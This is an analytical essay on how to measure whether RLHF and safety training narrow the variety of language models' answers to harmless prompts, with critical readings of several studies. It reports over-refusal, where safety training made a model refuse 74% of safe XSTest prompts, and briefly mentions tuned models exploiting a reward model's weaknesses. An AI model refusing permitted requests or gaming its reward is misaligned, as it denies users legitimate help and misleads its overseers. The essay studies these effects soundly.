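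They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model at T = 1, and computed the EAD wording score, the embedding distance and the NLI score. Within a prompt, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied on the first two scores, and there was no clear difference on the NLI score. Across prompts, the supervised model's summaries were only slightly more varied. On a chart of diversity against quality, the models' wording scores ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 within prompts and from roughly 0.85 to 0.87 across prompts. GPT-4, which judged quality, rated the RLHF summaries higher, so the model lost variety and gained quality in the same stage.

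Kirk and colleagues take the small gap in variety across prompts as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style or topic regardless of the post. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because 500 summaries of 500 different posts will differ from one another almost whatever the model does.

They repeated the experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models, and the two formulas gave completely different results. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models, with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. Each figure is an average over three splits of the training data.

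| Model and score | Per prompt: RLHF | Per prompt: supervised | Across prompts: RLHF | Across prompts: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M, wording (EAD) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| OPT 125M, embedding distance | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| OPT 6.7B, wording (EAD) | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| OPT 6.7B, embedding distance | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If a model wrote the same summary 16 times, and that summary never repeated a phrase, its wording score would be about 1/16, or 0.06. The largest RLHF model scored 0.07, so it must have produced nearly the same summary every time, like the invented model with one fixed answer per prompt. Yet its across-prompt scores match the supervised model's to two decimal places, and so does its NLI score (0.32 for both). An evaluator who used only the across-prompt formula would have reported that RLHF preserved diversity.

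Two of the general statements in the paper don't fit these figures. In embedding distance across prompts, the RLHF versions of OPT are less varied than the supervised ones at the four smaller sizes but not at the largest, although Kirk and colleagues write that they are consistently less varied. The per-prompt NLI score also fell at every OPT size, while the paper concludes from the LLaMA results that RLHF leaves the logical variety of the answers about the same. At 6.7 billion parameters, the OPT score went from 0.06 to −1.54 (on a different scale from the one used for LLaMA). A drop is expected when summaries are nearly identical, because each one entails the others.

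### Best-of-16 and the instruction-following models

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone causes the loss by using it for best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model at T = 0.7. Across prompts, the selected outputs were at least as varied as the supervised model's in wording and embedding distance, and GPT-4 rated the summaries above those from RLHF. The researchers conclude that the reward model can't fully explain the drop in variety that RLHF causes across prompts, which seems right.

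Kirk and colleagues tested best-of-16 only across prompts, so this result doesn't show that it preserves variety within one prompt. A per-prompt test would have needed 256 draws for every post. It would almost certainly have shown a loss, because if the top-scoring answer has a 30% chance of appearing in one draw, best-of-16 returns it 99.7% of the time.

Best-of-16 can narrow a model only so far, though. It can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as it was in a single draw, so the KL divergence from the model it samples from is at most log 16, or 2.8 nats. RLHF has no such limit, and at β = 0.05 its theoretical optimum multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by e²⁰, about 485 million, for each point of difference in reward. A developer who filters samples for safety with a graded score therefore runs a smaller risk of narrowing the model's answers than one who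 trains on the same score, although the advantage shrinks as n, the number of samples, grows.

Kirk and colleagues also tested general instruction-following models from AlpacaFarm, an open framework for research on human feedback. In initial experiments, they found no meaningful differences in diversity between the supervised and RLHF versions. They suspect this is because of the diversity scores, which suit single sentences better than long answers. They also point out that RLHF models write longer answers, which confounds most diversity scores.

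Another explanation, at least as likely, is that the supervised AlpacaFarm model may have had little variety left for RLHF to remove, because it had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the Olmo 3 Think line's loss of variety to similar training data, drawn from two teacher models. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation for AlpacaFarm. Either way, the null result is weak evidence that RLHF leaves answers to ordinary requests as varied as before, and later measurements on similar instructions showed large losses of variety over the whole of post-training. Skobelev and Fithian repeat the null result without the caveat about length, which makes it look stronger than it is.

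### Whether a stronger KL penalty protects variety

Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty that holds an RLHF model near its reference, may not protect variety. Kirk and colleagues trained the LLaMA summariser with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. The stronger penalties generally gave worse summaries, and the summaries were also less varied, both within a prompt and across prompts.

In theory, this shouldn't happen. The optimum, p·e^(r/β), approaches the reference as β grows. At β = 1, a one-point gap in reward changes the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of only 2.7. A strong penalty should pull the model back towards the supervised one, which had plenty of variety, so the model should lose quality but regain variety. The summariser lost both, so it can't simply have moved back. Something probably went wrong in the optimisation at high β, but the experiment doesn't show what.

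One candidate is the way training estimates the penalty. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q] − E_q[log p].

Minimising the first part spreads probability over many answers, while minimising the second favours answers that are already likely under the reference model. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes the penalty as a regulariser that diversifies the tokens while keeping them likely under the reference model.

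In the earlier five-answer example, where the reference gives A 40% of the time, a model that copies the reference has a KL of 0 and a model that always answers A has a KL of 0.92. If the penalty included only the second part, it would be 1.42 for copying the reference and 0.92 for always answering A, so a larger β would push the model towards a single answer.

Training code could drift in that direction, because it makes noisy estimates of the penalty from sampled tokens. The same paper reports that the AlpacaFarm code sets negative estimates to zero, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. The negative estimates come from text that the new model produces less often than the reference does. Under the full penalty, that text gets a bonus, which brings lost answers back. Setting the estimates to zero removes the bonus. Kirk and colleagues trained their summarisers separately from AlpacaFarm,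 so this may not have happened in their models, but it is an example of how a penalty that preserves variety in theory can fail to do so in code.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studied models that search for valid paths. Without a KL penalty, the variety of their answers fell continuously during training. A penalty preserved some of the base model's variety, but it lowered training accuracy and worked only if the base model was already reasonably capable. The theorem-proving runs of Kruszewski and colleagues also support using a penalty. In both tasks a program can mark answers right or wrong, whereas the summariser learned from a graded reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* lists a strong KL penalty among the usual remedies for collapse but says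 that collapse persists even with careful tuning.

A KL penalty probably helps preserve variety in some settings, but Kirk and colleagues found one clear case in which increasing it reduced variety. A large β, the weight on that penalty, is therefore not enough to show that harmless answers stayed varied. A developer still needs to measure the finished model's per-prompt variety.

### Formulaic openings in refusals

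Safety training visibly reduces the variety in how models begin their answers to harmful instructions. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from two safety-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions from the BeaverTails dataset. They then counted how often each five-word opening occurred. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of the answers to normal instructions and over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. About half of Llama's answers to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

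They also computed self-BLEU, which rises as the answers' wording overlaps. It was much higher for the harmful instructions than for the normal ones, adding to the strong evidence that refusals are formulaic. They treat 0.5 as the boundary between varied and collapsed answers because it separated the two kinds cleanly in every model they studied.

The paper describes the answers to normal instructions as diverse, but for two reasons its measurements can't show that safety training left those answers unchanged.

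The histogram appears to use one answer per instruction, so it measures variety across prompts. If safety training had made the model give a single fixed answer to each normal instruction, the 1,000 instructions would still have produced about 1,000 different answers with mostly different openings, and the most common opening might still have covered about 1% of them. A similar pattern has been observed in OPT 6.7B.

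The comparison is also between two kinds of instruction, but testing the claim requires comparing two models. We can't tell from the 1% figure whether the most common opening covered 0.3%, 1% or 3% of answers before the safety training.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a training method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which replaces stock refusals with ones that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They say that it improves safety "without sacrificing helpfulness". To support this for ordinary instructions, they measure how much the model's answer overlaps with one reference answer, using BLEU and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share.

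In the preference-training experiments, NEST lowered ROUGE-L for all three models compared with ordinary safety preference pairs. For Mistral, ROUGE-L fell from 20.8% to 18.7% and BLEU from 6.2% to 4.3%, while repeated runs varied by at most 0.05 points. Zhang and colleagues call the results comparable. The drop suggests that the answers changed relative to those of the comparison model, which was itself safety-trained. It doesn't prove that they got worse, because a good answer in different words also has low overlap with the reference.

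### Varying the person who asks

Asking the same question in every prompt and changing only the context keeps the variety of subjects from dominating an across-prompt score. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) uses this method to test whether a language model can stand in for a population of survey respondents.

Murthy and colleagues drew on an earlier study in which people picked, from 88 colour chips, the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person did this twice. For the models, they created 150 simulated individuals per condition and asked each for two colour codes per word. In one condition, the prompt gave the individual a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Other conditions added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, a Wikipedia sentence with its words scrambled, or nothing. Murthy and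 colleagues also tried higher temperatures.

The distance between two colours, ΔE, comes from a colour space that approximates human perception. Internal ΔE is the distance between one individual's two choices for a word, and population ΔE is the average distance between the choices of different individuals. In the terms of Kirk and colleagues, each individual is a prompt, internal ΔE is a per-prompt score with two answers, and population ΔE is close to an across-prompt score. The measure of diversity is the gap between them:

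d = average over individuals of |internal ΔE − population ΔE| / √2.

For people, d was 15.82, which means the two distances differ by about 22 units on average. People agree with themselves much more than with one another. No model's d came close to that. Whatever the persona, a model's simulated individuals differed from one another about as much as each differed from itself, as they would if every answer came from one shared distribution.

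The measure d shows whether the individuals differ, so a model with a low d may still name many colours. For example, d is 0 whether internal and population ΔE are both 60 or both 5. A safety intervention that narrowed every answer equally might therefore leave d unchanged.

Murthy and colleagues compared models with and without preference training on human or AI feedback. Preference training lowered d by 0.495, which is statistically significant but only about 3% of the human value. Gemma was an exception when they varied the temperature. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The researchers then used a clustering method to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability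 by 0.079, and the models were no more divided over politicians than over animals.

Naming the colour of chalk is a harmless request, so these results bear on the claim about harmless prompts. But they are about preference training in general, and the pairs of models are imperfect. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral, for example, come from the same base model by separate routes, so their differences don't all come from preference training. Tulu and Tulu-DPO are a cleaner pair, but Murthy and colleagues had to leave Tulu out of the colour task because it gave too many invalid answers. They also tested only models with 7 billion parameters. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

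Surprisingly, unrelated or scrambled sentences made the simulated individuals differ more than either the personas or a higher temperature did. An evaluator could therefore raise an across-prompt score by adding irrelevant text to the prompts, even if the model's range of ideas stayed the same.

### Different models and different wordings

Variety between models can move in the opposite direction from variety within a model. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared releases from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, structure and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly. A user who always asks one assistant would see a narrowing that someone who surveyed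 several assistants might miss. The trend reflects everything that changed between releases, so it is little evidence about the effect of safety training in particular.

How much a model's answers to one prompt vary also depends on how the user phrases the request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a 2025 claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. It reproduced the basic finding for single models. In the original data, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets of answers. The new experiments asked the models about each of 12 topics in six phrasings, with 50 answers to each.

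Under the phrasings with the strongest effect, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. It fell further as a share of all answers, from 39% to between 18% and 20%, but those figures imply that sortable answers also dropped from about four-fifths of the total to a little over half. The paper appropriately claims only that the answers became less concentrated on one idea, not that the models produced more ideas.

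If phrasing matters this much, a developer who tests one wording of each harmless request may find a loss of variety that would not appear with another wording, or miss one that would. A better design uses several wordings of each request, samples 16 answers to each wording before and after the intervention, and scores variety both within each wording and across all wordings of the same request. Pooling only answers to the same request keeps differences between topics from hiding a loss. For the village sports club, a model might always suggest a raffle in reply to one wording and a quiz night in reply to another. The answers would vary when pooled but not within either wording, so a club secretary who pressed "try again" would get the same suggestion every time.

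## Comparing models at equal answer quality

A diversity score goes up when a model makes mistakes. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to the village sports club request from a reference model. Two suggest a raffle, two a quiz night and two a bake sale. The other four are failures: one drifts into the history of the local league, one lists parish councillors, one becomes a cake recipe and one repeats the question. An evaluator who groups equivalent answers counts seven groups. After further training, the model suggests a raffle four times, a quiz night three times and a bake sale three times, so the evaluator counts three groups. The score has fallen by more than half, although the model still suggests all three useful ideas.

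This problem is worst when the reference is a base model. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version each answer a set of real chat prompts ten times. The base model's answers were more diverse, falling into 8.13 groups per prompt on average, compared with 2.58 for the tuned model. But a separate reward model gave the base model's answers a lower average score, 1.28 compared with 7.62.

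The second ratio means very little because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores would cut the ratio to 1.56 without changing which answers the reward model prefers. The gap of 6.34 points is more useful, and it is large. Two averages also can't show how many of the base model's eight groups were good ideas and how many were rambling.

### Scoring only the acceptable answers

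One remedy is to discard the bad answers from both models and score the rest. For the reference model, this is the same as sampling from the filter target, so any remaining loss of variety is among acceptable answers.

After discarding unacceptable answers, the evaluator has to compare the same number from each model. Suppose both models choose evenly among the same five good ideas, but 6 of the reference model's 10 answers are acceptable and all 10 of the tuned model's are. On average, six answers contain 3.7 different ideas and ten contain 4.5, so the tuned model looks more varied even though it draws on the same ideas. The evaluator can avoid this by sampling until each model has produced ten acceptable answers, or by measuring variety as the average distance between pairs of answers, whose expected value doesn't depend on the number of answers.

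In their study of the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the embedding distance between pairs of answers, first among all 16 answers to each prompt, then among only the correct ones for prompts with at least two. The fall in the second distance divided by the fall in the first gives the share of the lost diversity that is real narrowing. The rest comes from removing errors. For the finished Think model on school mathematics, the distance fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones, so about 70% of the loss was real narrowing.

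Some percentages in Karouzos and colleagues' text don't match their published scores, so the last column below is calculated from the scores for the finished Instruct model.

| Task | Real narrowing, as stated | Real narrowing, from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable format rules (IFEval) | 83% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
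| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | 10% |

For the finished Think model, the scores imply 95% on IFEval, 70 to 71% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP. Averaging over more models may explain some of the mismatch, but the MBPP figure is harder to explain that way. The text may have mistakenly given the share due to removing errors, since 38 is 100 minus 62.

Another of their measurements suggests that the narrowing on MBPP was substantial. They broke each working program into the nested pieces a compiler would parse it into, then counted how many pieces two programs shared. A score of 0 means the same structure and 1 means nothing shared. The score for working MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

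The HumanEval figure is weak evidence. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the distance among its correct answers comes from at most 23 problems, probably easy ones. The finished Instruct model solved 98% of the 164 at least once, so its distance comes from nearly the whole set. A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both models solve at least twice.

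The IFEval figure probably errs in the other direction, overstating the loss of useful variety. The checker tests whether an answer obeys rules about its format, so a rambling answer can pass. Some of the base model's "correct" variety therefore likely comes from poor answers. How much of the loss is counted as removed errors depends on how strict the checker is.

Karouzos and colleagues present their split as settling a dispute over whether the loss of variety is harmful or "just quality control". They cite Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) for the second view, and conclude that each view explains part of the loss, with the shares varying by task. That seems fair, although their scores point more towards real narrowing on every task except HumanEval. In mathematics there was little variety to lose, because the base model's correct answers were already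 much alike. On school problems, about 8.5 of its 16 answers were right, and those were equivalent to only 1.7 distinct answers by the Vendi score.

When the safety step is the only difference between the two models, errors usually explain much less of a fall in average distance, because the reference is a finished chat model that makes few mistakes on ordinary requests. If 3% of its answers are bad, at most 6% of pairs include a bad one, so removing all of them can't lower the average distance by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better quality therefore can't fully explain a fall from 0.30 to 0.20. If the reference is a base model that is wrong 44% of the time, 69% of pairs include an error, and better quality could explain nearly any fall.

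### Tracing quality against diversity

Discarding bad answers requires a yes/no test of quality. If quality is a matter of degree, the evaluator can instead run each model at several temperatures and plot answer quality against variety. Lower temperatures usually give better and less varied answers, so the points for each model form a curve.

In this invented example, quality is the average score from a judge and diversity is the average distance between two answers to the same prompt.

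| Model | Temperature | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reference | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Tuned | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Tuned | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

At a temperature of 1, the tuned model is 40% less diverse than the reference (0.24 against 0.40). But when both models have a quality of 0.80, the tuned model is a third more diverse (0.24 against 0.18), and at a quality of 0.70 it is 10% more diverse (0.33 against 0.30). If the training had only had the same effect as lowering the temperature, the tuned model's points would lie on the reference's curve, so the training improved on what lowering the temperature would do.

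Both comparisons are correct, and developers can easily quote the wrong one. For someone who used the product at a temperature of 1 before and after the training, variety fell from 0.40 to 0.24. The equal-quality result doesn't change that, but it does support the claim that the training improved the trade-off between quality and variety. To claim that harmless answers stayed the same, developers need a comparison at the settings people use.

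A model can lie exactly on the reference's curve and still not satisfy the stricter claim. For instance, the squared model in the earlier five-answer example was a filtered model at half the temperature, and it failed the flat log-ratio test.

The curves also need more data than a single comparison does. With 500 independent yes/no judgements, a quality of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02. The reference's diversity falls by 0.12 as its quality rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so an error of 0.02 in quality changes the reference diversity used in the comparison by about 0.024. The tuned model's lead of 0.03 at a quality of 0.70 could easily be noise, but its lead of 0.06 at 0.80 is less likely to be.

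The two curves overlap only between 0.70 and 0.80. To compare the models outside that range, the evaluator has to run the tuned model at higher temperatures or the reference at lower ones. Sometimes no temperature makes their quality match. On stories, an AI judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models to the base model in over 97% of comparisons, while the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept its variety and won about half the time. A base model that loses over 97% of comparisons may not match the tuned models' quality at any setting, and the evaluator then can't test whether it is more diverse at equal quality.

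Occasionally two models have equal quality without any adjustment. Two Olmo 3 models, one trained only by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed, each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The first model's correct answers were about twice as varied (0.119 against 0.055). When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers from each model, the first model's accuracy rose by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. They report the same pattern across mathematics tasks. Taking the most common answer also works better when wrong answers are scattered, so the variety of the correct answers may not be the whole cause.

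#### Reducing a curve to one number

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) drew such curves in *Control the Temperature* for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using 25 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. They plotted accuracy against the share of distinct word sequences among the correct answers. Several popular rules for cutting off unlikely tokens gave nearly the same curve. Switching between these rules therefore mostly moves the model along one curve, even if it changes the diversity score at a given temperature.

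Their own method did better, especially at higher temperatures. It uses a small classifier to predict where choosing a token at random is likely to spoil the answer, and takes the most likely token there. In one example, a model calculates the price of a pair of football boots. Writing "20" leads to the correct total of 115, while writing "30" leads to 105, so sampling at that point only adds mistakes.

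Troshin and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, after adding the point (0, 0) to every curve. This is reasonable for one model at one set of temperatures, but misleading for two models measured over different ranges. In the invented example, the reference's area is 0.179 and the tuned model's is 0.144, although the tuned model is more diverse at every quality they share. The reference's area includes a point at quality 0.60, which the tuned model did not reach because it was not run at a high enough temperature. Over the shared quality range, 0.70 to 0.80, the tuned model's area is 19% larger.

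Wang and colleagues also use the area, together with the share of the best overall frontier that comes from each method. They argue that no single measure is enough for open-ended tasks, so they pair 11 diversity scores with two quality scores and draw 22 charts. Their method uses the base model for some tokens and the tuned model for others, with a threshold that works much like a temperature. They report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest alternative that needs no retraining. A developer who used the method on a safety-trained model would have to measure harmful output again, because the added variety comes from a model with no safety training.

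### One attempt against 256

In theorem proving, an evaluator can compare quality and variety without scoring how similar the answers are. A program checks each proof. The chance that one attempt succeeds measures quality. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds also depends on variety, because some theorems can be proved only with an unusual approach.

Suppose a model proves a particular theorem in 1% of attempts, and training cuts that to 0.1%. Its success rate on a single attempt falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but its chance of finding a proof in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

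Kruszewski and colleagues ran this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a proof-checking program. They trained it in several ways on about 10,000 problems and tested each version on 200 others, with 256 attempts per problem. Their method always trains toward the filter target, and its setting α varies the objective from the forward KL at 0 to the reverse KL near 1. They also ran GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty unless the table lists one.

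| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO raised single-attempt success by almost 15 points, but within 256 attempts the trained model solved 162 of the 200 problems, while the starting model solved 173. The starting model caught up at around 16 attempts. The trained model also used fewer lemmas (proved results that a new proof can cite). The entropy of its lemma choices fell from 4.14 to 2.60, which is roughly the difference between choosing evenly among 63 lemmas and choosing evenly among 13. For the one problem whose proofs Kruszewski and colleagues examined more closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

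GRPO and α = 0.96 succeed about equally often in one attempt, so they can be compared at equal quality. Within 256 attempts, α = 0.96 solves ten more problems than GRPO, but that lead is probably inflated. Success in 256 attempts varies between 81.5% and 86.0% for the five α values from 0.95 to 0.99, with no clear trend, which looks like noise, and 0.96 is the best of the five. The five values average 69.8% in one attempt and 83.6% in 256, so the lead over GRPO is closer to five problems than ten.

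At the other end of the table, α = 0.25 solves only three more problems than GRPO with a KL penalty. The penalty kept most of the variety but lost most of the gain in single-attempt success. Only three problems became unsolvable under either method.

Safety evaluators can use the same approach on open-ended prompts by choosing an acceptable idea and calculating how likely it is to appear in a few tries. In the sports club example, the safety training cut the probability that the model suggests a wine tasting from 25% to 10%. If someone asks for five suggestions one at a time, the chance of seeing it at least once falls from 76% to 41%.

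### Weighting diversity by quality

A third remedy combines the two quantities into one score. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call it effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of answers sampled. For text, where validity is a matter of degree, they use a judge's quality score V between 0 and 1 for each answer, and score a pair as

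V(answer 1) × V(answer 2) × (1 − similarity).

Because each pair includes two quality scores, quality counts roughly twice. In the two-curve example, if quality and similarity are unrelated, the reference scores 0.60² × 0.40 = 0.144 at a temperature of 1, and the tuned model scores higher, at 0.80² × 0.24 = 0.154. If the evaluator multiplied by quality only once, the reference would score higher, at 0.240 against 0.192. Neither weighting is wrong, but they rank the models differently, so the single number is a poor basis for saying that the tuned model preserved variety.

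Shypula and colleagues first tested their measure on programs. They took 108 competition problems and removed the task, leaving only a description of the input, such as lists of four real numbers. A model could then write any function that accepted that input. They sampled 32 programs per problem. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. Checking programs by running them avoids using one language model to judge another.

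The comparison covered base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The table gives the effect of moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid answers, or judged quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Diversity without regard to quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |

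GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts. The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote stories that were much more alike but scored much higher for quality, and when the quality and variety scores were multiplied, the gain in quality outweighed the loss of variety. For programs, Shypula and colleagues also repeated the comparison on valid answers only, where the reinforcement learning models had far less semantic diversity than the supervised ones (−3.12). The Olmo 3 models showed the same pattern of fewer errors and a narrower range of good answers.

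Their main finding, that preference-tuned models have greater effective diversity than supervised ones, is weaker for DPO. DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was clear on stories, at 0.96 standard deviations, but on programs it was 0.39 and not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

The pairwise formula for programs may also contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a distance of 1 to any pair of one valid program and one broken one, whereas the formula for text gives such pairs a distance of 0, and Shypula and colleagues clearly mean to penalise errors. Under the printed formula, a model that writes the same working program 16 times and a broken one 16 times would score 0.52, the same as a model that splits 32 working programs evenly between two ideas. If the first model replaced its broken programs with the working one, its score would fall to 0. Anyone adopting the measure should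 give pairs with one broken program a distance of 0.

Even a correct version of the weighted score would be hard to use for testing a safety claim, because a safety intervention that removed half of a model's good ideas and improved the rest could leave the score unchanged. The score is most useful to people who are choosing a tool, for instance to generate ideas or synthetic data, and care how many usable answers a batch will contain.

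### When the quality score is the problem

All of these methods rely on the quality measure. In mathematics and theorem proving, a program checks the answers, and errors are rare. For most harmless prompts, the evaluator has to use a reward model or another language model as a judge, and that judge may have preferences that affect the result.

A judge that prefers typical answers might score a raffle and a quiz night 0.9 each and a sponsored silence 0.6. If the evaluator accepts only answers above 0.7 and training eliminates the sponsored silence, the evaluator will record the removal of a bad answer and miss the loss of variety that the method is meant to detect. If the judge prefers long answers, a model that learned to write more would score higher for quality without having better ideas. The evaluator would then compare it with the reference at a lower temperature, where the reference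 has less variety.

These problems get worse if the judge also supplied the reward during training. Shypula and colleagues cite earlier work in which training too hard against a reward model eventually produced incoherent or undesirable text. A reward model can score such text highly, so the tuned model might appear to do better at equal quality because it has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The evaluator should use a judge that was not used in training, check that its ratings match human ratings on a sample of answers, and compare answers of similar length. Reading the answers the judge rejected also helps, because any good ideas in them will be missing from the result.

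Safety training makes it especially hard to choose a judge, because developers often want a judge to reward caution. In the sports club example, a judge that penalized any mention of alcohol would score the wine tasting low. The evaluator would then attribute the fall from 25% to 10% to quality control, although nobody had said that a wine tasting was an unacceptable answer. To prevent this, the developer should write down what counts as an acceptable answer to harmless prompts before training starts, and apply the same standard to both models.

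Some requests have no standard for judging answer quality. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate answers to questions about contested values, and the finished Think and Instruct models won more than 90% of comparisons with the base model. They treat these ratings as supplementary, partly because AI judges have known weaknesses on creative and value-laden tasks. They also note that their diversity scores can show that a model's answers have narrowed, but not which perspectives were lost. If a judge prefers balanced answers to such questions, it will rate every one-sided answer as low quality, and a model that gives the same careful summary 16 times will look like an improvement. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the user wanted, which neither axis of the chart measures.

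## Safety training with a penalty for drifting on harmless prompts

Some safety methods try to prevent changes to harmless answers during training, instead of looking for them afterwards. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from just before the safety step and trains the working copy on two sets of prompts. On harmful prompts, the model learns to refuse. On harmless prompts, it incurs a penalty whenever its probabilities differ from the frozen copy's. If p is the frozen copy and q is the model in training, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

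loss = average of −log q(refusal | x) over harmful prompts + average of KL(p‖q) over harmless prompts.

RLHF penalises KL(new‖reference) on every prompt, so its penalty also works against the refusals the developer wants. The loss above penalises KL(original‖changed) only on harmless prompts, and this penalty grows when the changed model becomes less likely to give answers the original gave. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger RLHF penalty left a summariser less varied, but because of these differences their result is weak evidence about this recipe.

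For each harmless prompt, the training code takes one answer, computes the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every step, and adds up the results. If the frozen copy wrote the answer by plain sampling, the total is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers, and Amini and colleagues recommend this calculation for measuring it. If a different model wrote the answer, the penalty may compare the two models on text that neither would produce.

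Although a model with enough capacity could refuse every harmful prompt and match the frozen copy on every harmless one, real training ends in a compromise between the two goals. Training also applies the penalty to just a few thousand harmless prompts, so testing how well it worked requires comparing the model with the frozen copy on harmless prompts outside the training set.

### Refusing political manipulation but answering political questions

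In *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), a team at Multiverse Computing trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. The refusal loss covered 32,000 to 40,000 harmful prompts, depending on the version. The model wrote nearly all the refusals itself when instructed to refuse.

The KL term covered different mixtures of harmless prompts. One set had about 5,000 general prompts from SafeChain, a safety dataset. Another had about 5,000 harmless political questions, each paired with a harmful request. In one pair, the harmless question is what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful request is to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Many people would consider the second request acceptable, and the paper describes the boundary as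 a choice for each deployment. A third set had 11,955 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as questions about shooting in competitive games.

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse many harmless prompts. After four passes through one version of the data, it refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%, but also 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Adding the SafeChain prompts to the KL term greatly reduced refusals of safe prompts. With the answers that came with SafeChain, the XSTest refusal rate was 15.2% in one matched comparison and 25.2% in another. With answers written by Qwen3-8B instead, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%. This fits the estimation argument, but the team also checked the new answers for refusals, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. XSTest refusal rates also varied by up to 8 percentage points between runs that differed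 only in random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The team generated its own answers at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. The penalty therefore rarely covered the frozen copy's less common answers in full, and a model loses those answers first as its range of answers narrows.

The team evaluates the model only on refusal rates and unsafe-response rates. They don't report KL divergence on held-out harmless prompts, a diversity score or a sample of several answers to one prompt. The divergence would have been easy to measure, because the safety training changes only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), and switching the adapter off restores the original model. The training code already does this to compute the penalty.

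The average KL(original‖changed) on XSTest is at least the KL between the two models' refusal rates, because sorting answers into "refusal" and "anything else" can't raise the KL, and neither can pooling the prompts. This lower bound is 1.23 nats for a rise in refusals from 2% to 74%, but only 0.013 nats for a rise from 2% to 5.2%. Refusal rates give no upper bound, because the other answers can change by any amount.

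### Training against learned disturbances

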